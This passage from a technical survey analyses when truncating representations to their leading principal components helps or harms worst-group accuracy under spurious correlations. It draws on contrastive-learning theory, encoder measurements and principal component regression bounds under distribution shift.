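At $g = 0.3$ the spurious entry has only 8% of the total variance, but the top component still includes some of it because of the covariance between the two entries. If we start with a direction that uses only the invariant entry, which has variance 1.25, and tilt it to give the spurious entry a small coefficient $\epsilon$, we lose about $1.14\epsilon^2$ of variance by moving away from the larger entry. The covariance adds about $0.48\epsilon$, which exceeds the loss when the tilt is small enough. The direction of greatest variance therefore always includes some of the spurious feature when the two entries are correlated.

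Computing the SVD on data in which $y$ and $a$ are independent removes the covariance between the two features, so the principal components are the features themselves. At $g = 0.3$ the top component is the invariant feature, and a rank-1 probe therefore has 97.7% accuracy in every group. Mixing the two features thus lowers minority-group accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in this case.

Removing the correlation doesn't help when the spurious feature is larger. At $g = 3$ the top component becomes purely spurious, and a probe fitted along it on the original training data gets 2.3% in the minority groups, slightly worse than before. At $g = 1$ the two variances are equal, so without correlation the SVD has no unique top component. Even a tiny positive correlation makes the diagonal the top component, so worst-group accuracy is 50% whether the correlation is 0.8 or 0.01.

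A similar problem affects methods that use labels to find the spurious direction. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) point out that a classifier trained to recognise grassland may use a cow's horns as a clue, because cows usually stand on grass. Removing the direction it finds would then also remove information about the cow. They instead estimate the animal and background directions together and require them to be perpendicular. Principal components are also perpendicular, but this alone does not prevent one component from mixing animal and background.

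### Losing an invariant feature

Truncation can also do harm when there is no spurious feature at all. Replace the spurious entry with a second, smaller invariant one, so that the representation consists of $y + 0.5e$ and $0.2(y + 0.5e')$. The covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The full-rank probe gives the second entry five times the weight of the first, which makes up for the second entry's smaller size. The two noise terms then partly average out, and accuracy is $\Phi(2\sqrt{2})$, or 99.8%. The top component has 98.7% of the variance but barely uses the second entry, whose influence is only 3% of the first's. Accuracy at rank 1 is 98.0% in every group. Discarding the remaining 1.3% of the variance therefore raises the error rate about eightfold, from 0.23% to 1.95%.

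Statisticians have long known of this danger in principal component regression. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, criticised the growing habit of dropping components merely because their variance was small. One of his examples is predicting the height of the cloud base at an airport from the air temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which the air would be saturated). The two rise and fall together, so the leading component is roughly their sum, but cloud height depends on humidity, which is related to their difference. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, the last component was approximately this difference, and it was easily the most important predictor despite having only 0.4% of the variance.

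Jolliffe's examples concern regression, but classification has the same problem. *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions* (Chang, 1983) proved that components with larger eigenvalues do not necessarily better separate two normally distributed populations. In one of Chang's generated datasets, the useful information was in the largest and smallest components.

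### Relative variance and training correlation

The table collects the cases. Rank 2 is full rank, and the SVD uses the correlated training data unless the row states otherwise.

| Features | Rank | Majority groups | Worst group | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant and spurious, any $g$ | 2 | 99.4% | 89.9% | 98.5% |
| Invariant and spurious, $g = 0.3$ | 1 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| The same, SVD on uncorrelated data | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
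| Invariant and spurious, $g = 1$ | 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 94.8% |
| Invariant and spurious, $g = 3$ | 1 | 98.4% | 3.3% | 88.9% |
| Two invariant | 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Two invariant, one smaller | 1 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Whether truncation helps the worst group depends on the variance of the spurious feature relative to the invariant one, and on how strongly the two are correlated in training. For a training correlation $\rho$ between 0 and 1, comparing the two values of $r$ shows that rank 1 beats full rank when

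$$g^2 < \frac{0.25}{1.25 - \rho^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, the limit is $g \approx 0.64$, where the spurious entry has 41% of the invariant entry's variance. At the limit, the second component is uncorrelated with the label, so the full-rank probe gives it no weight and truncation changes nothing. Including the second component makes the probe rely more on the background when $g$ is below the limit and less when $g$ is above it.

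A stronger correlation raises the limit. If bird and background agree in 95% of examples, as in Waterbirds, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the limit is about 0.75. A spurious feature with $g = 0.7$ falls between this limit and the one for 90% agreement. Truncation lowers worst-group accuracy from 89.9% to 86.4% when agreement is 90%, but raises it from 80.8% to 85.2% when agreement is 95%. The stronger correlation puts slightly more of the background into the top component, but it increases the full-rank probe's reliance on the background by much more.

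*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) analyses worst-group error using two similar quantities, the relative strength of the two features and the imbalance between groups. In that model the noise is the same in every direction, so a larger feature is also easier to distinguish from the noise. Here $g$ changes only size, and this alone lowers worst-group accuracy at rank 1 from 97.0% to 3.3%.

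A strong ridge penalty achieves nearly all of truncation's gain when the spurious feature is small, and fails almost as badly when it is large. As the penalty grows, the weights shrink towards zero but their direction approaches $b$, for which $r = 0.8g^2$. In this limit, the worst-group accuracies for $g$ = 0.3, 1 and 3 are 96.8%, 62.3% and 4.4%.

We cannot distinguish these situations from the spectrum alone. Replacing $g = 0.3$ with its reciprocal, about 3.3, swaps the roles of the two entries and multiplies both eigenvalues by the same constant, so the top component has 95% of the variance in both cases. But worst-group accuracy at rank 1 is 97.0% in one case and 3.0% in the other.

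## Where spurious and invariant features lie in the spectrum

The two-feature example set the size of the spurious feature by hand, using the factor $g$. In a real network, training determines how much variance each feature has. Whether truncation removes the background or the bird therefore depends on which one the network learned to encode more strongly.

Many probed networks were trained without labels, using contrastive learning. This method makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each image, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours. The network learns to give views of the same image similar representations and views of different images dissimilar ones. The random alterations, called augmentations, largely determine which features become large.

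### Contrastive learning as a form of PCA

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning*, divide the properties of an image into a set $z_R$ that augmentation leaves alone and a set $z_U$ that it changes. Two views $x$ and $x^+$ of one image share $z_R$ but have separate random draws of $z_U$. A third view, $x^-$, comes from an unrelated image. The network $\phi$ minimises the average of

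$$\ell\big(\phi(x)^\top(\phi(x^+) - \phi(x^-))\big),$$

where $\ell$ falls as the first view becomes more similar to the second than to the third.

The link to PCA is clearest for the loss $\ell(t) = -t$. Let $\phi_{z_R}$ be the mean representation of all views with the same $z_R$, and $\phi_0$ the mean over all views. Once $z_R$ is known, $x$ and $x^+$ are independent, so the average of $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x^+)$ equals the average of $\lVert\phi_{z_R}\rVert^2$. The unrelated view contributes $\lVert\phi_0\rVert^2$. The loss is therefore

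$$-\big(\mathbb{E}\lVert\phi_{z_R}\rVert^2 - \lVert\phi_0\rVert^2\big) = -\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\phi_{z_R} - \phi_0\rVert^2 .$$

Minimising it maximises the variance that remains after averaging over augmentations. PCA has the same objective, except that it allows only linear functions and does no averaging.

A second theorem covers more realistic losses, under three assumptions:

- Images with different $z_R$ never coincide, so $z_R$ can in principle be read off the image.
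- Every representation has the same length $B_r$, and it changes at a bounded rate within each of a finite number of regions.
- The loss is convex, decreasing and bounded below, as the logistic loss is.

The best representation then ignores $z_U$, and it encodes each feature in $z_R$ once $B_r$ is large enough. When the features take finitely many values, the required length is smaller for a feature that often differs between two random images whose other $z_R$ features match.

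Shi and colleagues call $z_U$ "spurious" and $z_R$ "invariant" based on how they respond to augmentation, not how they relate to the label, so the result favours truncation less than these terms suggest. A lake is still recognisable after a crop and a colour shift, so a Waterbirds background belongs largely to $z_R$, and the theorem implies that the network encodes it along with the bird. The theorem doesn't establish whether the bird or the background accounts for more variance.

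A correlation between bird and background makes it harder for a network to encode both. Suppose each of two kinds of bird makes up half the images and appears on its usual background 95% of the time. Two random images then show the same bird on different backgrounds with probability 0.5 × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, compared with 25% if there were no correlation. The probabilities are the same for different birds on the same background, so the network needs a longer representation before it encodes the two features separately.

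A linear version of the theory predicts the variance of features when the pretraining data mixes $T$ tasks, each with some features that all tasks share and some of its own. If the two kinds are equally numerous, the shared features keep their full variance, while a task's own features keep only $1/T$ of theirs on that task's data. With ten tasks, the task's own features account for only 9% of the variance. If the label depends equally on both kinds, truncating to the shared features discards that 9% and loses half of what determines the label. Truncation can therefore remove useful features even when augmentation has removed every nuisance.

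The experiments fit this account, although they measured accuracy, not the variance of each feature. Shi and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 with MoCo v2, a contrastive method, and fitted a probe for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The probe's accuracy was 88.4% after pretraining on similar images, but 75.6% when the pretraining data also included house numbers, traffic signs and a wide range of other photographs.

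The theory also assumes unlimited pretraining data. In *PCA++*, Wu, Sun and Yang study a linear method that learns from pairs with the same signal and different backgrounds. Aligning the pairs is enough to recover the signal when the background varies mildly, but not when it varies strongly or when the data has many dimensions. A nuisance that augmentation changes every time can therefore still enter the learned directions if it is large enough. They address this by forcing the projected features to have equal variance and no correlation.

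### When augmentation preserves the background better than the bird

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, show how the background can come ahead of the bird. They use an augmentation graph, whose nodes are all the possible views. The weight between two nodes is the probability that both are views of the same image. For a loss closely related to the standard contrastive one,

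$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big],$$

the best representation matches its inner products to the graph's matrix as closely as its number of entries allows. This is the Eckart–Young problem again, so the representation consists of the matrix's leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The matrix becomes small enough to solve by hand if we merge all the views in each group. Take four groups of equal size, in the order landbird on land, landbird on water, waterbird on land, waterbird on water. Given one view, let the other view of the same image fall in the same group with probability $\rho$. It shows the same bird on the other background with probability $\alpha$, the other bird on the same background with probability $\beta$, and differs in both with probability $\gamma$. The matrix is

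$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \rho & \alpha & \beta & \gamma \\ \alpha & \rho & \gamma & \beta \\ \beta & \gamma & \rho & \alpha \\ \gamma & \beta & \alpha & \rho \end{pmatrix}.$$

Augmentation can remove the features that distinguish a landbird from a waterbird. A tight crop, for example, may cut out the bill and feet and leave brown feathers that could belong to either. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (2025) studies such failures and identifies random cropping as a cause. It reduces the number of mismatched pairs by applying a truncated SVD to the images before pretraining, whereas truncation before a probe is applied to the learned representations.

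The four eigenvectors do not depend on the probabilities. The last two columns of the table give the eigenvalues for $\rho = 0.72$ and $\gamma = 0.02$.

| Eigenvector | Encodes | Eigenvalue | $\alpha = 0.08$, $\beta = 0.18$ | $\alpha = 0.18$, $\beta = 0.08$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | nothing | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | background | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ | 0.80 | 0.60 |
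| (1, 1, −1, −1) | bird | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | whether the two match | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The background's eigenvalue exceeds the bird's by $2(\beta - \alpha)$. When $\beta > \alpha$, which Hamidieh and colleagues describe as higher spurious connectivity, the second eigenvector encodes the background and the third encodes the bird.

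A representation that keeps only the first two eigenvectors then gives a landbird and a waterbird on the same background identical coordinates. A probe trained on correlated labels can use only the background, so it misclassifies every minority image. Adding the third eigenvector restores the information about the bird. Centring removes the constant first eigenvector, so these two cases correspond to truncation ranks $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. When $\alpha$ is larger, $k = 1$ keeps the information about the bird and discards the background, which is the best outcome for truncation.

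Because each row of the matrix sums to one, the background's eigenvalue is also one minus twice the probability that two views disagree about the background. The theorem of Shi and colleagues can be expressed on the same scale. If augmentation redraws a two-valued feature at random, the views disagree half the time and the eigenvalue is zero, so the feature disappears. The eigenvalue is one if augmentation never changes the feature. In this model with equal groups, a feature's place in the spectrum depends on how well augmentation preserves it, not on whether it predicts the label.

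Unequal group sizes push the bird feature further down the spectrum. The augmentation is the same as before, so two views disagree about the bird 20% of the time and, independently, about the background 10% of the time, but bird and background now agree in 95% of the pretraining images. When the matrix is normalised for group sizes, the leading eigenvector after the constant one has an eigenvalue of 0.84 and mixes the two features, with about 2.4 times as much weight on the background. The next eigenvector is roughly the difference between bird and background, and its eigenvalue is only 0.18, compared with 0.60 for the bird when the groups were equal. A probe needs this direction to correct its mistakes on minority images, but a truncation based on explained variance is now more likely to discard it.

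A network can also lose the bird feature during pretraining, before any truncation. If its representation has too few entries to hold all the leading eigenvectors, pretraining drops the later ones. *Which Features are Learned by Contrastive Learning?* proves a related result, that contrastive learning suppresses features when the representation is too small and training also minimises the size of the weights.

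### Dominant directions during training

The graph describes the best possible representation, which a network may not reach. *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa et al., 2025) instead studies how the spectrum develops during training. It associates failures on spurious correlations with an early reliance on the dominant singular directions of the feature matrix. A related workshop paper, *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features* (Ghanooni, Wagner et al.), gives theoretical and empirical evidence that spurious features tend to dominate these early directions. The resulting representation has low rank and contains little else for a later classifier to use.

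Ghanooni and colleagues' remedy is to add a term to the training objective that pushes the eigenvalues of the feature covariance towards equality. The term needs no class or group labels. They report consistent gains in robustness and transfer for SimCLR, which contrasts views of different images, and SimSiam, which only matches views of the same image.

These gains suggest that ordinary contrastive training leaves useful features too small, which is when truncation does damage. They don't prove it, because the extra term also changes which features the network learns. Measuring how much group and class information each direction of the finished representation carries would give stronger evidence. Truncation also makes less sense after training with the extra term, because when the spectrum is flat, the singular values give almost no basis for choosing which directions to keep.

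Two other lines of research also place spurious features near the top of the spectrum. Holstege and colleagues associate spurious features with simple features, and simple features with large eigenvalues. *Self-supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (2024) penalises rank to make a helper network biased.

### What individual components contain

Measurements on trained networks are less uniform. *K-CLUE* (2026) examines the first ten principal components of several frozen encoders applied to cell nuclei from tissue stained for Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells. A brown dye, DAB, marks the Ki67-positive nuclei, so the amount of DAB is close to the feature that a classifier should use. The slide that a nucleus came from is a plausible spurious feature, because preparation and scanning vary between slides.

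In four encoders, including a ResNet-101 and a DINOv3 vision transformer, the correlation with DAB is strongest at the first component and weakens afterwards, so truncation would preserve the useful feature. In HoVer-NeXt, a network for finding and classifying nuclei, the first component mainly follows the area of the nucleus. Its correlation with DAB is only 0.238, compared with 0.838 for the second component. Truncating to the first component would therefore lose most of the stain information, which keeping the second as well would recover, much as in the four-group matrix.

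UNI2 and Virchow2, two encoders pretrained on pathology images, are the worst cases. Slide identity is associated with all ten of their leading components, and *K-CLUE* concludes that their dominant variance reflects how the image was acquired. A probe truncated to those ten components would still have access to slide identity. The analysis doesn't show whether the probe would use it, because that depends on how strongly slide identity is correlated with the label in the training data. The seven encoders therefore differ in what truncation to a few components would keep, even for the same kind of image, and pretraining on pathology images does not guarantee that the useful feature accounts for the most variance.

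Backgrounds also appear in the leading components of some general-purpose encoders. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), on visual representations for planning, finds that the first component of DINOv2, SimDINOv2 and iBOT correlates with backgrounds and distracting objects in a simulated maze. It cautions that this may not hold for every encoder or environment. Darbinyan and colleagues found that keeping 20 components lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which also suggests that the leading components encode backgrounds.

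The trailing directions also carry some class information. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) fits a logistic regression to a 64-dimensional satellite representation of each pixel to distinguish cropland from other land. The first 15 components hold about 90% of the variance and the first 43 hold 99%. Accuracy is 90.2% with two components and rises steadily to 92.3% with all 64, still increasing slightly at the end. The first two components therefore hold most of the class information, but truncating to them would raise the error rate from 7.7% to 9.8%. These accuracies are averages over a class-balanced sample, so we can't tell from them whether the last components help all regions equally.

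In language models, features may not separate along the spectrum at all. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) takes the difference between the average representations of two groups of texts with different meanings and computes how much of it falls into nuisance directions, which should be unrelated to meaning. The normalised amount is around 0.001 with a decomposition designed to separate meaning from nuisance, but roughly 0.3 to 0.7 with PCA, across models from the LLaMA, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. If individual components contain both meaning and nuisance, no choice of $k$ can cleanly separate them.

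### Why the order differs between networks

The pretraining objective explains some of the disagreement. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) computed principal components for eight vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and compute a vector for each. Six were trained at least partly to fill in hidden patches. In these six, leading components separated left from right and top from bottom, regardless of what the image showed. The other two did not show this pattern: DINO, trained only to match views of the same image, and DeiT3, trained with labels. The hidden-patch task is the likely cause, because iBOT, one of the six, adds that task but has the same architecture and type of position encoding as DINO.

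To confirm that these components ignored content, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues scored each one by how similar its responses to real photographs were to its responses to 50,000 synthetic noise images. The highest score was at least 0.75 in every network trained on hidden patches and below 0.75 in the other two networks. Suppressing the high-scoring components improved segmentation and nearest-neighbour classification. This suppression is nearly the reverse of truncation, since it removes certain leading directions and keeps the trailing ones.

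Patch position is a nuisance but not a spurious feature of a whole image, because every image has the same positions. Averaging over patches should remove much of the position information before the representation reaches a probe. The result still shows that a training task can fill leading directions with information that is useful for that task but irrelevant to the label.

The four-group matrix shows why augmentation matters. If cropping often removes the bird but leaves some water, the background survives better than the bird and moves ahead of it in the spectrum. Augmentation that replaces backgrounds would have the opposite effect, but choosing it requires knowing that the background is spurious. Stronger augmentation may also help more generally. *Deep Contrastive Learning is Provably (almost) Principal Component Analysis* (2022) proves that, in a network whose hidden units each see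 a separate part of the input, strong augmentation favours solutions that combine features over those that capture a single dominant one. However, strong augmentation of the wrong kind also damages the invariant feature.

Fine-tuning on biased data can change the order of features that pretraining produced. For example, suppose an input $u$ has one entry for the bird and one for the background, a linear layer $W$ maps it to the representation $Wu$, and the output is $v^\top W u$. While the outputs are near zero, a step of gradient descent on the logistic loss changes $W$ by a multiple of $v\,b^\top$, where $b$ is the average of $y\,u$ over the training data. If the bird entry equals the label $y = \pm 1$ and the background entry matches it in 95% of the images, then $b = (1,\ 0.9)$. The step therefore moves each representation along the single direction $v$, by an amount proportional to the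 bird entry plus 0.9 times the background entry.

Fine-tuning thus enlarges a direction that already mixes the two features, and truncation would keep it. The direction that distinguishes bird from background stays about as small as it was after pretraining. This calculation covers only the start of training. *Which Features are Learned by Contrastive Learning?* finds that, under a contrastive loss that uses labels, gradient descent first learns subclasses within each class and later unlearns them. Landbirds on water are such a subclass, so the background's position in the spectrum could depend on when training stops. Research on truncated weight updates is based on the guess that spurious patterns lie in trailing directions, but these are directions of the weight change, not of the features.

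Broad distinctions also tend to come earlier in the spectrum than fine ones. *LiteEmbed* (2026) applied PCA to representations of 75 classes from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The classes came from five broad categories (dogs, cats, vehicles, food and buildings). Along the first component, classes in different categories were on average 5.02 times as far apart as classes in the same category. Later components encoded finer distinctions. By analogy, a probe that separates birds from vehicles could drop its trailing directions and stay about as accurate. On Waterbirds, the difference between a waterbird and a landbird is finer than that between a lake and a forest, so the background would be more likely than the bird type to come first. Truncating the same representation could therefore suit one task and not another.

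Even when the order is known, the directions that vary together in the labelled data may differ from those that vary together in the pretraining data. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that finds principal components in unlabelled data and then fits a linear regression on separate labelled data. If a discarded direction is correlated with a kept one in the labelled data, part of the discarded direction's effect on the label "leaks" into the kept direction's weight.

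In the two-feature example with $g = 3$ and an SVD on uncorrelated data, the rank-1 probe's entire weight comes from leakage, because the background it keeps predicts the label only through its correlation with the discarded bird. Njaradi and colleagues find that strong compression is best when unlabelled data is plentiful and labels are scarce, but they test on the same distribution as the labelled data, where leaked weight still helps predict the label.

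## What theory guarantees under distribution shift

Most theory about PCR measures error on new data from the training distribution, where a spurious feature still helps. *Calibrated Principal Component Regression* (2025), which corrects the bias caused by a hard cut-off, lists this restriction to the training distribution as a limitation of its analysis. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lets the test data follow a different distribution. Its results favour truncation over ridge regression but rest on assumptions that a spurious correlation can break.

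### Source and target covariance

The training inputs come from a source distribution and the test inputs from a target distribution. The source covariance $\Sigma_S$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over source inputs $x$ after subtracting the source mean, and its eigenvalues are $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_p$. The major directions are its first $k$ eigenvectors, and the minor directions are the rest. The target covariance $\Sigma_T$ is the same average over target inputs, still subtracting the source mean, so a difference between the source and target means also counts as variance.

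In both distributions, the response is $y = x^\top\beta^\star + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $v^2$. The excess risk of a fitted weight vector $\hat\beta$ is its squared error on the target beyond that of the true weights $\beta^\star$:

$$R(\hat\beta) = (\hat\beta - \beta^\star)^\top \Sigma_T (\hat\beta - \beta^\star).$$

An error of 0.1 in the weight along a direction with target variance 4 therefore adds 0.04. The same error adds almost nothing if the target inputs barely vary along that direction.

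### Why ridge regression learns slowly

Training data provide little information about the weights along minor directions. This is harmless on the source distribution, where those weights hardly affect predictions. Tang and colleagues prove that it stays harmless under a shift if the target inputs also vary little along the minor directions overall.

Their Theorem 4 covers the opposite case. The $k$ major directions have source variance 1, and a number of minor directions proportional to $\sqrt n$ have source variance proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. In the target, every direction has variance 1. For large $n$, with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ grows, the excess risk of ridge regression is at least

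$$C\,\frac{\min(\lVert\beta^\star\rVert^2,\ v^2)}{\sqrt n}$$

for some constant $C > 0$, whatever the penalty $\lambda$.

We can see why by writing out the risk approximately. Suppose there are $m$ minor directions with source variance $\mu$, the signal lies in the major directions, and $a = \lambda/n$. Then

$$R \approx \lVert\beta^\star\rVert^2\Big(\frac{a}{1+a}\Big)^2 + \frac{v^2}{n}\left(\frac{k}{(1+a)^2} + \frac{m\mu}{(\mu+a)^2}\right).$$

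The first term comes from shrinking the signal, and the last comes from the noise that the probe fits along minor directions. A larger penalty reduces this noise but shrinks the signal more. With $m = \sqrt n$ and $\mu = 1/\sqrt n$, the two terms balance at about $\lambda = n^{3/4}$, where each is roughly $1/\sqrt n$. PCR avoids this tradeoff because it sets the minor weights to zero without shrinking the major ones.

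The table gives approximate excess risks for $k = 10$ and $\lVert\beta^\star\rVert^2 = v^2 = 1$.

| Examples | Minor directions | Source variance of each | No penalty | Best ridge | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.0019 | 0.000011 |

With 10,000 examples, the unpenalised weights would have an excess risk of only 0.011 on the source distribution. Almost all of their error on the target comes from noise that is not visible in the source data.

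The problem changes between the two rows because the minor directions become weaker and more numerous as $n$ grows. With a fixed set of features, even unpenalised regression eventually reaches an error of order $1/n$. Theorem 4 therefore applies to data in which some directions always remain hard to learn, and does not imply that ridge regression is permanently worse on any one dataset.

### What PCR needs to do better

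Tang and colleagues analyse a version of PCR that finds the directions on half of the data and fits the regression on the other half. Their Theorem 5 assumes that $\beta^\star$ lies entirely in the major directions. If the estimated directions are accurate enough and $n$ is large enough, the excess risk is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$v^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\mathcal T)}{n} + \lVert\beta^\star\rVert^2\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_k}\right)^2\lVert\Sigma_T\rVert\,\Delta^2, \qquad \mathcal T = \Sigma_{S,k}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{T,k}\,\Sigma_{S,k}^{-1/2},$$

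where the subscript $k$ restricts each covariance to the major directions.

The first term is the error from estimating $k$ weights from noisy responses. If the two covariances share their eigenvectors, $\operatorname{tr}(\mathcal T)$ is the sum, over the kept directions, of target variance divided by source variance. It equals $k$ when these variances are the same in the source and target. A kept direction whose variance is ten times as large in the target adds 10 to the sum instead of 1, so truncation does not protect against shifts along the directions it keeps.

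The second term comes from error in estimating the directions. The subspace error $\Delta$ measures the distance between the span of the estimated directions and that of the true ones. It is zero if the spans coincide and at most one. When $\Delta$ is positive, the kept directions tilt slightly into the minor directions, so the probe is again sensitive to the minor directions. The largest target variance, $\lVert\Sigma_T\rVert$, multiplies this error, so a severe shift requires more accurate estimates.

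Lemma 6 bounds the subspace error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for some constant $C$,

$$\Delta \le C\sigma^4\,\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}}\sqrt{\frac{r + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\lambda_1}\sum_j\lambda_j .$$

The constant $\sigma$ limits how often the inputs take extreme values, and the effective rank $r$ is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. Since the risk depends on $\Delta^2$, both parts of the bound fall as $1/n$.

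The bound on $\Delta^2$ also depends on the inverse square of the gap between the last kept eigenvalue and the first discarded one. If $\lambda_1 = \lambda_k = 1$, raising $\lambda_{k+1}$ from nearly 0 to 0.9 makes the bound about 100 times larger, even with $r$ unchanged. The guarantee is therefore weak when the eigenvalues decline gradually.

Tang and colleagues checked the rates by simulation, with ten major directions, about $\sqrt n$ minor ones and noise of variance 0.1. On a log-log plot of excess risk against $n$, averaged over ten runs at each sample size, the slope was −0.99 for PCR and −0.48 for ridge regression with the best penalty, $\lambda = n^{3/4}$. Reducing excess risk tenfold therefore required about ten times as much data with PCR and more than a hundred times as much with ridge regression.

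This advantage depends on the spectrum. *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (2024) finds that, without distribution shift, ridge regression with the best penalty always beats PCR when all directions have equal variance.

PCR can also fail when all the signal lies in the leading directions. *De-floored Principal Component Regression* (Zhao, 2026) considers data with no distribution shift in which many weak directions together add a nearly constant amount $a$ to the sample eigenvalues. PCR then multiplies the signal along a direction of variance $s$ by roughly $s/(s+a)$, which is one half when $a = s$, and no choice of rank avoids a loss of this order. Zhao proposes subtracting an estimate of $a$, the average of the discarded eigenvalues, from each kept eigenvalue in the regression formula.

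Zhao's result is consistent with Theorem 5, because in Zhao's setting the effective rank grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound in Lemma 6 stops shrinking. This requires far more weak directions than training examples. A ResNet-50 probe on Waterbirds has 2,048 features and 4,795 examples, so this particular failure is unlikely there.

### Test features in the span of the training features

Agarwal, Shah and Shen (2020), in *On Model Identification and Out-of-Sample Prediction of Principal Component Regression*, assume that the true feature matrix has low rank $r$ and that we observe it with added noise and possibly missing entries. They make no assumption about how the true training and test features are distributed. PCR with $k = r$ removes much of the noise.

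The main condition is subspace inclusion, which requires every true test vector to be a linear combination of true training vectors. Training data contain no information about the weight along a direction in which they never vary, and PCR sets that weight close to zero. Under subspace inclusion, this doesn't affect test predictions, because the true test vectors have no component in such a direction. If the nonzero singular values are also of similar size, and the numbers of features, training examples and test examples grow in proportion, the expected test error falls as $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors.

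In one simulation, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 features and 1,000 training examples. They built four test sets with the same span as the training data, using normal or uniform random factors with either the original variance or five times as much. PCR's errors on the four were similar. They then compared a test set with the same span but the larger variance to one with a new span, drawn by the original random procedure. The error was almost a thousand times larger with the new span. They conclude that PCR needs subspace inclusion rather than matching distributions. However, the distributions matched only in that the same procedure generated both matrices, since the test vectors lay in a different subspace from the training vectors.

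Their method also differs from a truncated probe at test time by removing noise from the test features with a separate SVD, which requires a batch of test inputs. It maps the result back to the original features before applying the weights, so the directions cannot get out of order.

The theory covers only truncation at the true rank, which removes noise but no signal. If the features are only approximately low-rank, Agarwal and colleagues expect an additional error equal to the length of the part of $\beta^\star$ outside the top $r$ components. They call this error unavoidable for a rank-$r$ approximation.

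### Signal in a discarded component

Tang and colleagues include this loss in a more general version of their bound. If $\beta^\star_{-k}$ is the part of the true weights on minor directions, the bound gains two terms:

$$\frac{\lVert\Sigma_{T,k}\rVert\,\lVert\Sigma_{S,-k}\rVert}{\lambda_k}\,\lVert\beta^\star_{-k}\rVert^2 \;+\; (\beta^\star_{-k})^\top\Sigma_{T,-k}\,\beta^\star_{-k} .$$

Neither term contains $n$, so more data cannot reduce them. The last term is the signal that truncation deletes, weighted by its variance in the target.

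Suppose, as in the earlier example of an SVD on unbalanced data, that a bird coordinate and a background coordinate each have variance 1 and that their correlation in training is 0.9. The leading and trailing directions then have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The response is the bird coordinate plus noise of variance 1, so the true weights on bird and background are (1, 0). With unlimited data, keeping only the leading direction gives weights of (0.5, 0.5), so the probe relies on the background even though the response does not depend on it.

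| Correlation in the test data | Rank 1, unlimited data | Full rank, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0011 |
| −0.9 | 0.95 | 0.0019 |

These are excess risks, and always predicting zero would have an excess risk of 1, so the truncated probe is almost useless when the correlation reverses. Truncation also discards all the signal if the response depends only on the last principal component. Every other component is then uncorrelated with the response, so PCR at any rank below full predicts only the mean.

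We can also work out when discarding a direction is worthwhile. Suppose direction $j$ has source variance $\lambda_j$, target variance $\tau_j$ and true weight $\beta_j$. Discarding it costs $\tau_j\beta_j^2$, while estimating its weight without a penalty costs about $\tau_j v^2/(n\lambda_j)$. Discarding is therefore better when

$$\beta_j^2 < \frac{v^2}{n\lambda_j} .$$

The target variance cancels, so a shift along this direction makes the choice between keeping and discarding it more important but doesn't change which option is better. In the example, $\beta_j^2 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_j = 0.1$, so discarding the trailing direction helps only with fewer than about 20 training examples.

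Trailing components are sometimes useful in real data. Besides the cloud-base example, Jolliffe cites three published regressions. In a chemical engineering problem with nine variables, one of the six important components accounted for only 0.06% of the variance. In a prediction of the monsoon's arrival from ten weather variables, the most useful components were the eighth, second and tenth, in that order. In an economic example, two components with 0.25% and 0.04% of the variance both belonged in the regression. Jolliffe notes that the original proposal chose components by their association with the response, and that selection by variance alone came later.

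Statisticians have also tried to explain why PCR often works despite such cases. *On principal components and regression* gives a probabilistic explanation for the common observation that responses correlate with leading components. *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors* (Jones and Artemiou, 2018) proves that, under certain assumptions, a response is more likely to correlate strongly with leading components than trailing ones.

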